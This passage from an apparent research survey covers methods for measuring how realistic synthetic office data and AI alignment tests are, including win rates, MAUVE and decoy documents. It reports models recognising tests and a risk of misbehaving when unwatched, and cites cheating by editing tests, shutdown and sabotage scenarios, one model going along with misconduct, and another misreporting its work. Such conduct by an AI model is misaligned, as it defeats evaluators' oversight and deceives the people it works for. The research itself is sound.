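Employees' use of AI can explain only some of the signs that workplace text is synthetic. An employee who has a model polish an email still sends it through a real server, attaches a real file and addresses a colleague whose name the model didn't invent. Repeated names, impossible dates and missing attachments are therefore suspicious even where everyone writes with AI.

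People's use of language models makes human writing harder to collect for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to gather human answers from crowdworkers, but did not use the answers as a baseline because they suspected that models had written most of them. People certainly wrote the Enron emails, but those are about 25 years old, and their style would seem dated in a simulated 2026 office.

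## How can the realism of a synthetic corpus be measured?

A synthetic corpus can avoid every known sign of being synthetic and still differ from real company records in ways nobody thought to check. To measure its realism, its makers can ask experts to judge the records, test whether people or programs can tell them from real ones, compare statistics, or try the records on a practical task. Each method misses something, and most need real records for comparison.

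### Asking people who know the work

Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* reports that 90% of domain experts rated the company's synthetic data as realistic or very realistic. The figure follows a description of CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark of generated customer records, but Huang and colleagues report lower figures in their paper on that benchmark. In their study, 66.7% of experts gave the business-to-business version one of the top two ratings, and 62.3% gave the consumer version one of those ratings.

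The 90% figure comes from *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier and simpler environment. Ten people who used Salesforce every day rated the records of a fictional shoe company, and nine chose one of the top two ratings. With only ten raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%, so the newer data may be just as realistic as the old.

CRMArena-Pro recruited people in sales jobs who used Salesforce several times a day. Each participant spent 5 minutes looking around the simulated company, 45 minutes attempting five tasks from the benchmark, and 10 minutes rating what they had seen on a five-point scale and explaining their ratings. The paper lists ten participants for each version. Since 62.3% can't be a share of ten people, the percentages probably pool ratings of several types of record.

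People can judge the data better after working with it for 45 minutes than after looking at a few screenshots, but 45 minutes is too short to notice repetition across records, such as half the customers complaining in the same words. The participants also had no real company's records to rate for comparison, so nobody knows how real records would have scored. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem with Chimera by having their experts rate real logs too.

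### Telling real from fake

A blind test measures realism with a score instead of opinions. The tester mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic emails, hides the labels, and asks a person or a program to sort them. A sorter that can't tell the difference will get about 50% right.

The best possible score depends on how much the two sources differ. If h(s) is the probability that the real source produces text s, and m(s) is the same for the synthetic source, the total variation distance between them is

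TV = ½ Σ |m(s) − h(s)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, start from a standard result called Le Cam's lemma. For the best possible test, the share of real texts called synthetic plus the share of synthetic texts called real equals 1 − TV. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is half of that sum, so

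best possible accuracy = 1 − (1 − TV)/2 = 1/2 + TV/2.

Suppose the phrase "just circling back" appears in 6% of real emails and 9% of synthetic ones, and a reader has no other clue. The total variation distance for this clue is ½ (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, which limits the reader's accuracy to 51.5%. The reader can reach that limit by labeling emails synthetic if they contain the phrase and real if they don't.

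Now suppose the reader gets 1,000 emails that are either all real or all synthetic. A real batch contains the phrase about 60 times, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and a synthetic batch about 90 times, with a standard deviation of 9. A reader who calls the batch synthetic whenever the count is 75 or more is right about 96.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the emails are independent, so that finding the phrase in one doesn't make it more likely in the next. Real emails aren't independent, because replies quote earlier messages and some people use the same phrase every day. If the emails came in threads of five that either all contained the phrase or all lacked it, 1,000 emails would provide only as much evidence as 200 independent ones, and the best accuracy would fall to about 79%.

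Even so, a corpus can pass a blind test on single emails but fail one on whole mailboxes, and an agent at work may read hundreds of emails. The formula gives the limit for a perfect reader, but it doesn't measure how well current models combine faint clues.

The same point divided researchers over whether anyone can reliably detect AI-written text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used a limit on the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random synthetic text a higher score than a random human one:

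AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and model-written text is 0.1, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.595 on a single text, which is close to chance. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that detection improves with several texts from the same source. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the distance means collecting about four times as many. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The single-text limit matters for a teacher judging one essay, but the result for multiple texts is more relevant to a synthetic company, which supplies thousands.

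### Training a classifier to find the fakes

People get tired of sorting real emails from synthetic ones, so researchers often train a program to do it. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called a classifier two-sample test. Researchers label records as real or synthetic, train a classifier on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy close to 0.5 means the classifier could barely distinguish the two.

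A classifier's accuracy at telling real data from synthetic data gives a lower bound on how much the two differ. If it gets 80% right on an equal mix, the total variation distance between them is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, apart from sampling error. A score near 50% proves much less, because a better classifier might still tell them apart.

*PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built on credit-default data, treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the generator has duplicated real records. A plausible reason is that a copied record in the test set closely matches a real one in the training set, so the classifier labels it real. A company that generated a corpus from its own email should check for such copies, because a copied email can expose its author.

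The classifier can score high for a trivial reason. If every synthetic email lacks a message identifier, it can reach 100% without learning anything about the writing. It helps to check which features the classifier relies on, fix or remove the trivial ones, and train it again.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how a generator fails. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* reports two further measures. Alpha-precision is roughly the share of synthetic records that fall within the typical range of real ones, and beta-recall is the share of real records that fall within the typical range of synthetic ones. A generator that wrote the same believable status update 5,000 times would score well on alpha-precision but very poorly on beta-recall.

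### MAUVE

A widely used score for text combines both kinds of failure. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compute it in four steps:

1. A language model converts each text into an embedding.
2. A program sorts the embeddings of the real and synthetic texts together into k clusters.
3. It calculates the share of real texts in each cluster (P) and the share of synthetic texts (Q).
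4. It compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for values of λ between 0 and 1.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q|R) = Σ Q(j) log(Q(j)/R(j)),

which is 0 if Q and R are the same. KL(Q|R) is large when the generator often writes things that people rarely write, and KL(P|R) is large when it rarely writes things that people often do. Each value of λ gives a point with the coordinates exp(−c KL(Q|R)) and exp(−c KL(P|R)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 if P and Q are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap.

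Suppose there are only two clusters, short replies and everything else. Short replies make up 40% of the real emails and 10% of the synthetic ones. If λ is ½, the mixture has 25% short replies, and the two divergences are about 0.072 and 0.054. With c set to 5, the point is roughly (0.70, 0.76), compared with (1, 1) for a perfect match.

In tests on web text, news and stories, Pillutla and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on MAUVE, and that its scores matched human judgements more closely than earlier measures did. The models were GPT-2 and one of its contemporaries, and their text was much easier to distinguish from human writing than text from today's models.

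Later work has found weaknesses in the score. *SOL* (2026) reports that it depends on the number of texts and clusters, and that with the standard setting of one cluster per ten texts it was still changing at 5,000 texts. With one common type of embedding, replacing random words near the beginning of each text did not change the score.

Other embedding models have the opposite problem and ignore the end of a long text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five, used in earlier studies, that by default process only the first 75 to 256 tokens. Seventy-five tokens is roughly 55 words, which is shorter than the median Enron email. The same synthetic data also scored higher with some weaker embedding models than with a stronger one, so a high score may only mean that the embeddings are poor.

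The score can also depend heavily on text length. *GEMCo* (2026), which presents a releasable substitute for private counselling conversations, split the real messages at their median length. MAUVE between the short and long halves was only 0.060, although both came from the same conversations. A synthetic mailbox might therefore score low mainly because its emails are too long. Scores are easier to interpret alongside a score for two random halves of the real data, computed with the same sample sizes and settings.

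MAUVE's biggest limitation for a simulated company is that it treats each text as a separate sample. Shuffling the senders and dates of all the emails in an archive would not change the score for the message texts. The score also would not show whether an invoice contradicts an incident report.

### Who writes to whom, and when

Network and timing statistics measure some of what MAUVE leaves out. Miao and colleagues, for example, compared replies, bursts and weekend activity in simulated and real email. Such statistics take little computation, and a company could publish many of them without revealing what anyone wrote.

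The right values to aim for are less clear, because real email archives differ so much that a simulator matching one would look badly wrong next to another. Miao and colleagues describe the Enron emails as fast-paced, formal exchanges within a small organisation, and those of the internet standards community as burstier technical discussions across 135 working groups. *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication* (2026) compares Enron with Jmail, a partly redacted archive centred on one person and covering about ten years. That person wrote 21.79 messages a day, while the main Enron users averaged 0.93.

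A statistic can also improve for the wrong reason. *PreScience* (2026) simulated future scientific papers and the earlier work they cite, and tracked the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two items linked to the same third item are also linked to each other. The coefficient moved towards the real value as the simulation went on, but this happened because synthetic papers connected previously unrelated work and later synthetic papers cited the same combinations. Similarly, a simulated office could reach a realistic reply rate because its employees answer emails that no real person would have sent.

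The simulated papers also lacked the seasonal changes in topic found in real ones. A synthetic company could easily have the same fault, with no rush at the end of the quarter and no quiet week after Christmas. Nobody will notice this unless they measure it, as Glasser and Lindauer concluded about their own data.

### Testing whether the records are useful

Another approach is to use the synthetic records for a task and check whether the results hold for real ones. Suppose a company wants a program that predicts which customer emails will lead to a cancellation. Researchers train one version on synthetic emails and another on real ones, then test both on real emails held out from training. If the two perform about equally well, the synthetic emails contain the patterns needed for this task.

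*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) also runs the test in reverse, training on real data and testing on synthetic data. A higher score isn't always better in this version. If the program does better on synthetic emails than on real ones, the synthetic emails are probably too easy, perhaps because every unhappy customer states the problem clearly in the first sentence.

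Synthetic data can be useful without being realistic. PersonaTrace's emails, for example, were good training material even though they differed noticeably from real ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, notes that usefulness and realism also overlap in MAUVE, because the embedding should ideally capture whatever matters for the intended use.

The most informative realism test for agent environments would be to run several agents in both a synthetic company and a real one, and check whether the same agents succeed, fail and misbehave in both. No one seems to have published such a comparison for a whole workplace. Alignment tests would be especially hard to compare this way, because few companies would let researchers tempt an agent to leak their real secrets.

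### The realism win rate

Alignment researchers mostly want to know whether the model under test can recognise the test. They could count how often it says it suspects a test, but a model may suspect one without saying so. They could also show a judge model one transcript at a time and ask how realistic it is. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this with ratings from 0 to 10 in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real transcripts as tests, including ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

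They therefore preferred to compare transcripts in pairs. The judge sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, is aware that one is synthetic, and ranks them by realism. The researchers repeat this with many real transcripts and calculate

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic ÷ all pairs.

A judge that can't tell the difference should give a win rate of about 50%. A high win rate can therefore mean either a realistic test or a poor judge, and Kissane and colleagues found that judges varied widely in their ability to spot tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the model under test as its own judge. They regard suspicion the model voices as a lower bound on its evaluation awareness, and its ability to pick out the test when asked as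 closer to an upper bound.

The choice of real transcripts also matters, because if they are all harmless coding sessions, a judge can identify the test transcript by picking whichever one has more at stake. Kissane and colleagues used one set of 25 of Kissane's own coding sessions and another of 30 transcripts, including harmful requests and conversations with vulnerable users from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

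The researchers checked for this bias by comparing real transcripts with each other. Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank the harmful conversations as less realistic than the coding sessions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so less. A perfectly realistic test about a harmful request could therefore have a win rate well below 50%, so a fairer target would be the win rate of real conversations on similar subjects.

Kissane and colleagues also tried hiding one test among many real transcripts. They dropped this method because the transcripts were often too long to fit in context together and the judge could look for the one that differed from the rest. In one case, the judge's output included the observation that the test was much longer than the others, but this difference came from the choice of WildChat conversations and doesn't apply to tests in general.

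### How robust is the win rate?

Menon and Aranguri (2026) tested whether the order of the two transcripts affects the result. They used Petri to generate ten transcripts, five about resisting a shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, and compared them with ten technical conversations from WildChat. Two judges each compared every pair three times in each order, for a total of 300 comparisons per judge in each scenario.

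Both judges were more likely to call the synthetic transcript realistic when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and as "a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias, but paired comparisons can still make synthetic transcripts seem more realistic than separate ratings do. When the same judges rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10, no synthetic transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. In the paired comparisons, averaged over both orders, synthetic transcripts won between 4.4% and 7% of the time when Opus 4.5 was the judge, and between 28% and 45% when Sonnet 4.5 was. Sonnet 4.5 could evidently recognise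 synthetic transcripts when it saw them alone, but became less certain when it saw them beside a real one.

This seems to conflict with the finding that raters mistake real transcripts for tests when they rate each one separately. But the two studies used different real transcripts and worded the rating question differently. Menon and Aranguri chose long technical conversations and excluded role-play and fiction, so their transcripts were probably harder to mistake for tests.

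Menon and Aranguri leave open whether separate ratings or pairwise comparisons better reflect the kind of awareness that matters. A model under test sees one situation without a real one to compare it with, which is a reason to take the separate ratings seriously. The low ratings of the synthetic transcripts therefore weaken a win rate of 40% as evidence of realism. But ratings need a control too, so researchers who report them should also report how the judge rated real transcripts. The study used only twenty transcripts and two judges from one developer, so the effects could be much larger or smaller with other transcripts or judges.

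The win rate applies to a whole transcript, including the task, the user and the target's own behaviour. A test can lose because of an implausible request even if the mailbox is flawless. To separate these effects, Kissane and colleagues also ran routine coding tasks with nothing suspicious in them. To test a corpus, researchers with access to a real mailbox could show the judge 50 emails from it beside 50 from a synthetic one.

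### The missing real data

Few developers of synthetic workplaces have made such a comparison. Sutradhar and colleagues say it should cover word counts, sentence lengths, response times and the range of tones, as well as habits that are harder to measure, such as replying "sounds good" to everyone to end a discussion. They state that they did not measure how closely WinSyn's emails match real company data. Flynt tested whether OrgForge's documents agree with the simulator's own log, but an unrealistic company's documents could also pass that test.

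Realism is hard to measure partly because real company records, the natural basis for comparison, are private and often confidential. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, instead uses 50,046 emails sent by Enron employees as its human reference for email, and 250,000 messages from open-source projects on Discord, a chat service, as its reference for workplace chat. All its human texts predate ChatGPT, so they are free of AI writing but also out of date. They also weren't written in response to the same prompts as the models' texts, so they can't show what a person would have written in the same situation. SlopBench therefore claims to measure only the distance from a particular reference collection, not from human writing in general.

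A company could avoid part of the problem by making the comparison itself. It could train a classifier to distinguish its own email from a synthetic corpus, then publish only the classifier's accuracy and the features that identified the synthetic messages. It would have to keep the classifier private, because a model trained on confidential email can reveal some of that email's contents.

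## Does more realistic data stop models from recognising a test?

An agent in a simulated finance department might suspect it is being tested because every email arrived exactly on the hour, or because the finance director asked it to hide a loss from the auditors. More realistic data would fix the timestamps, but the director's request would look just as strange in a real company's mailbox.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, call these environment-driven and task-driven suspicion. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They think task-driven suspicion doesn't necessarily spoil a test. If an agent gets the same kind of request in real use, it will be suspicious there too, so the test still predicts how it will behave at work.

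Real requests sometimes trigger this suspicion. Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real but harmful WildChat conversations, and about 1% of each model's responses expressed a suspicion of being tested. But the argument covers only requests that agents receive in real use. Many alignment tests concern situations that have rarely or never happened, so a model could reasonably treat any such situation as a test. For example, an agent might have permission to edit the shutdown script and learn that a newer model will replace it.

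### Copying the software around the agent

In an ordinary Petri test, the auditor invents the target's tools, and some of them are suspiciously convenient. Souly and colleagues intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers to learn what tools it uses and how it handles long sessions, then built an imitation of it on top of Petri. The auditor, Sonnet 4.5, still played the user and made up the tool results.

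To test this environment without a suspicious task, the researchers started from real Claude Code sessions by the institute's staff. A model summarised the task in each session, and the auditor simulated new sessions with the same tasks. Each model under test then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick out the test. Most did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

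The same software was less convincing in scenarios about research sabotage. The target was a research assistant inside an AI company, given tasks such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. It could secretly do these tasks badly. Sonnet 4.5 still rated the imitation less test-like than ordinary Petri in 74% of pairs. But every model that Souly and colleagues checked could tell these scenarios from real sessions, and the models often cited the high stakes in their reasoning.

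The institute also varied the purpose of the research while keeping the software the same. Models mentioned tests less often when the research had a routine goal, such as improving performance in mathematics, than when it concerned safety. Across all the scenarios, with reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. A model could mention the possibility without believing it, and the models often went on to reason as if the work were real.

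Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the models, so their experiment can't show whether a more convincing environment would have changed how often models sabotage research.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, which it could search and then copy or adapt. They tried this in five debugging scenarios. In each, the user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test contains a condition that no correct code can satisfy. The target can cheat by editing that test.

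Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and, with extended reasoning, the judge. The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. A rate of about 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell tests from real sessions. The library also worked better than a filter that sends implausible moves back to the auditor. Codebases less relevant to the scenario did only slightly worse than closely matched ones, although the auditor was then more likely to write all the code itself instead of using the library.

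To find out which clues the library had removed, the researchers had another model read the judge's reasoning in cases where the judge had correctly identified the test. The description "too clean" appeared much less often when the test used real material. That description fits the Summit Bridge mailbox, as well as a codebase written just for the evaluation, with one bug, one failing test and no leftovers from earlier work.

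The judge also flagged unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often, but it flagged contradictory tool results slightly more often. The auditor was still making up the target's inputs, and a real codebase is harder to keep track of than a small invented one.

The library did much less for a scenario about shutdown. The target, Claude Sonnet 4, is working through a queue of coding tasks with administrator rights when an alert announces that a new model will replace it. The model can edit the shutdown script. Even with the library, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario around a detailed machine-learning project made the story more plausible and raised the win rate to 15.0%. Adding the library's real prompts, tools and code to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

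### Realistic messages in an unrealistic conversation

A companion study tried to improve the user's messages instead. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 describe the opening messages of WildChat conversations, then taught base models to write each message from its description. They trained two of the models on pairs of descriptions and messages, and gave a third a prompt with many examples. They also had Haiku 4.5, a chat model, write messages from the descriptions.

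The base models' messages were much harder for a judge to tell from real ones than Haiku's were, even when Haiku also had many real examples in its prompt. All the generators did worse on requests to a coding agent, which their chat examples hadn't covered, so a generator of office email would probably need real office email to learn from.

The researchers then let the auditor use one of the base models in five scenarios about sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with a user. The win rate for the opening message alone rose from 23% to 47%, which is close to chance. The win rate for whole conversations did not improve.

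The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but it still often cited the harmful subject and the neat way the story unfolded. The researchers also checked cases where the judge had mistaken a real conversation for the test. In those cases, the reasoning often cited the harmful subject but rarely the way the story unfolded. So the judge treats harmful subjects as a sign of a test even in real conversations, whereas the neat story is a flaw that a better auditor could fix.

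A workplace email thread can have the same problem. Each email might sound like the employee who supposedly wrote it, but the thread moves from a first doubt to a full confession in five messages, with no interruption, delay or change of subject.

### Revising every move

Anthropic had already added a check on the auditor in Petri 2.0. A separate model, the realism filter, reads each move before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. The filter is hard to calibrate because it has to keep whatever the test needs, and it sometimes removes too much or too little.

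Anthropic tried the filter and a set of manually improved scenarios on ten models. For Claude models, the median drop in voiced suspicion was 37.2% with the filter, 21.7% with the improved scenarios and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a model that voiced suspicion in 20% of transcripts would still do so in about 10.5% after a 47.3% drop.

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further with a method they call critique refinement. It repeats the following steps for each of the auditor's moves:

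1. The auditor drafts a message, tool result or other move.
2. A copy of the target model reads the draft along with the transcript so far, and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that seems more real.

In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds of revision, and the four winners then compete in a knockout tournament. The researchers ran this version on 149 of Petri's scenarios. For a separate set of 24 coding scenarios, they used Dish to run each model inside its developer's real coding software. The table gives the realism win rates.

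| Model under test | Ordinary Petri → critique refinement (149 scenarios) | Ordinary Petri → real coding software (24 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not in this comparison | 1% → 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

With so few coding scenarios, only the gains from real software for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Real software also did not reduce the suspicion that models voiced unprompted. Using both methods gave the highest win rate for every model in the coding scenarios, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

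Critique refinement is expensive, so Ahlqvist and colleagues tested whether the money would be better spent on giving the ordinary auditor more attempts. They let it take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches in each test. The approach that produced the worst behaviour exposed more misbehaviour than critique refinement but was less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic approach had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement in the same comparison. More attempts are therefore better for a researcher who only wants to find misbehaviour, while critique refinement is better for one who worries that the model is behaving well because it recognises the test.

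The target model helps write the test, chooses between versions and then judges the result, so the method might only fit the test to that model's idea of realism. One of the researchers partly addressed this objection by reading transcripts that an automated judge had flagged for voiced suspicion, mostly without knowing which method had produced them. The researcher rated suspicion as lower with critique refinement in 31 scenarios, higher in 4 and the same in 17. This supports the finding about voiced suspicion, but nobody has made a similar human check of the win rates.

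Voiced suspicion can also disappear much sooner than the ability to recognise a test, so measuring it alone can overstate progress. In an earlier version of the experiment, with eleven rounds of revision, Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion fell from 0.19 to below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so the model could still pick out the test in 89% of pairs when asked.

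### Making a test realistic can change what it tests

Critique refinement sometimes made a scenario look less like a test by removing or weakening what it was meant to test. In a trial with Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, but a score for how faithfully the auditor followed its original instructions fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

The loss was largest for GPT-5.5, whose score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 in the main version. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to its critiques, only about 9% of which mentioned the specific aim of the test, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In ten scenarios where the problem had been especially bad, the tests stayed much closer to their purpose when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead. The gains in realism also persisted in scenarios where the auditor had followed its instructions about as well as before, so drift from those instructions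 does not explain the gains.

Making a test more realistic can change the situation the model faces, even when the test's general purpose stays the same. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitors a power station and can notify the regulator. In the ordinary version, it finds evidence that the plant is under-reporting its emissions. It alerts the regulator, and does so again after a director orders it to stand down. In the refined version, no permit limit is exceeded, nobody orders it to stand down, and the plant manager is available. GPT-5.5 raises one alert through the authorised channel, states that no limit was exceeded, and leaves the rest to management.

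GPT-5.5 behaved better in the refined version, but it also had much less reason to do anything drastic. The comparison can't show whether making the original crisis look more real, without changing anything else, would have improved its behaviour.

### Does realism change behaviour?

Across all 149 scenarios, critique refinement made the tests longer, more gradual and less explicit about harm. On average, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved worse on the refined tests, while GPT-5.5 behaved better.

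The new misconduct looks a lot like ordinary office misconduct. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.6 helps a law firm decide which documents to withhold from the other side. It objects that a legal argument is unsound, but after a partner tells it not to spend more time on the matter, it drafts entries that rely on that argument. The number of transcripts in which Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with misconduct like this, or with a sympathetic user's mistaken view, rose from 4 to 19.

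Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work or skipped a required step, with clear cases in 14 transcripts, up from 5. In one, it reported that a compliance notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. In another, it emailed supplier data to a vice-president without the manager's review that its instructions required, a requirement that the ordinary version of the scenario did not include.

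These results could mean that models behave worse when they are less suspicious of a test. They could equally mean that models are less likely to refuse a harmful request when it is presented as routine work, whether or not they suspect a test. The refined tests changed the wording of the request, the amount of pressure and the length of the task as well as the realism, so they can't show which explanation is right.

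Kissane and colleagues came closer to a clean comparison by using the same five debugging scenarios with and without the library of real material. Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less in the realistic versions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more, but the uncertainty was large.

This isn't strong evidence that realism has no effect. With a win rate of 32.8%, the judge still picked out the test about two times in three. A model that misbehaves only when it is almost certain it isn't being tested would probably have behaved well in both versions. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility.

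In Anthropic's tests of the filter and improved scenarios, most kinds of misbehaviour other than unprompted initiative also stayed at similar rates, while models said less often that they suspected a test.

More realistic tests can also make a model look safer. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini agents, in which making the environments more realistic and removing some of the nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from realism, which is also the problem with the power-station scenario. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that unrealistic tests always understate the danger.

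### Newer models are harder to convince

Souly and colleagues got near-chance results for ordinary coding with realistic software. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried the same idea with newer models. They took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and compared each simulation with the original session. The task was the same in both, so an unusual request couldn't give the test away.

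Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, and real coding software raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of the four models. Combining them was not reliably better than using the more effective one alone. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% even with the best single method, so something other than the task was revealing that these were simulations.

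The two studies used different real sessions, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the change between model generations. However, a comparison within the later study suggests that stronger models are better at spotting simulations. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared each ordinary Petri simulation with all 50 real sessions, the simulations' win rate was 46.9% with Haiku 4.5, 31.3% with Sonnet 4.6, 21.8% with Opus 4.7 and 14.1% with Opus 4.8. The transcripts were not identical, because each model judged simulations in which it had been the target. Still, the trend is fairly clear, and an environment that convinces today's models may not convince the next generation.

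Recognising a simulation also differs from recognising an alignment test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. A model can look more dangerous than it is if it believes the targets are fake, or safer than it is if it suspects an alignment test.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra concluded in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other six models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified one in 45% of its answers when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Some of that gap may arise because the question prompted the model to think about a purpose it had previously ignored.

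Later Anthropic models took fewer unauthorised actions in these challenges, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at noticing tests.

How often a model suspects a test does not show how much the suspicion matters. For the system card (the published safety assessment) of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, since a model that double-checks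 its arithmetic because it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that postpones a theft.

### What better records can fix

All these experiments involve coding, chat or situations that an auditor improvises. None of them varies the size or quality of an office corpus, so we can't infer from them how much less suspicious an agent would be with 5,000 emails in its mailbox instead of 50, or with emails that real employees wrote.

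Real codebases made coding tests look less "too clean", so adding old projects, irrelevant threads and half-finished documents to a shared drive would probably do the same for office tests. This may be harder to achieve, though, because anyone can download a real codebase with years of history, while a current company's mailbox is rarely available.

A prepared corpus in working software should also prevent some of the contradictions that arise when an auditor improvises. This might reduce the kind of suspicion about fabricated results seen in GPT-6 Astra, at least for searches and files, because the software would actually run the agent's commands. The contents could still contradict each other, so the corpus would need the consistency checks that an event log makes possible.

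A more realistic mailbox won't make an implausible request plausible. In the shutdown scenario, a better story helped more than real material did, and in the chat experiment, realistic opening messages didn't make up for an unnatural conversation. Test designers probably need to work on the records, the request and the simulated user together, because convincing invoices won't help much if the simulated finance director behaves implausibly.

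Another option is to start with real use and change as little as possible. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one method that replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. Another method gives a new model the first part of a de-identified conversation and lets it continue, and models suspected a test about as often as they did in real traffic. Neither method requires inventing an environment, but both require access to real sessions. Continuing a conversation also tests a model only in situations that users have already created, which leaves out most of the rare and dangerous ones.

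## What has computer security learned from planting fake documents?

Security engineers wrote fake files for suspicious readers long before anyone tested AI agents. A decoy document is a fake file that a defender leaves on a computer so that opening it reveals an intrusion. A honeytoken is any planted item that works this way, such as a false medical record, credit card number or login. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open or use one, so an alarm usually means an intruder or a dishonest employee, though occasionally it is an honest mistake.

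In the 1980s, Cliff Stoll wrote fake classified documents and attached alarms to them while hunting a hacker at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, who turned out to be selling secrets to the KGB. Writing such bait by hand is slow. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that generates tax forms, receipts and similar papers in bulk, containing logins that the researchers monitor. The researchers were mainly worried about insiders, because access controls do little to stop people who already have permission to use a system. Insiders also know the company, so the fakes have to be convincing.

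### What makes a good decoy

Bowen and colleagues define believability with an experiment. An adversary sees a decoy and a randomly chosen authentic document, and has to pick the authentic one using only what is in the two documents. For a perfect decoy,

Pr(adversary picks the authentic document) = 1/2,

which is the same standard as a realism win rate of 50%. They doubt that anyone can generate perfect decoys automatically, and their list has several other properties:

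- An enticing decoy is one the attacker chooses as readily as the documents they came for.
- A conspicuous decoy takes few actions to find. A file on the desktop takes none.
- Decoys are variable if an attacker who has already seen N of them, and knows they are fake, is still at chance on the next one. A sentence that appears in 100 decoys would let the attacker find them all with one search.
- Decoys are non-interfering if the owner of the computer can get at the real files as easily as before.

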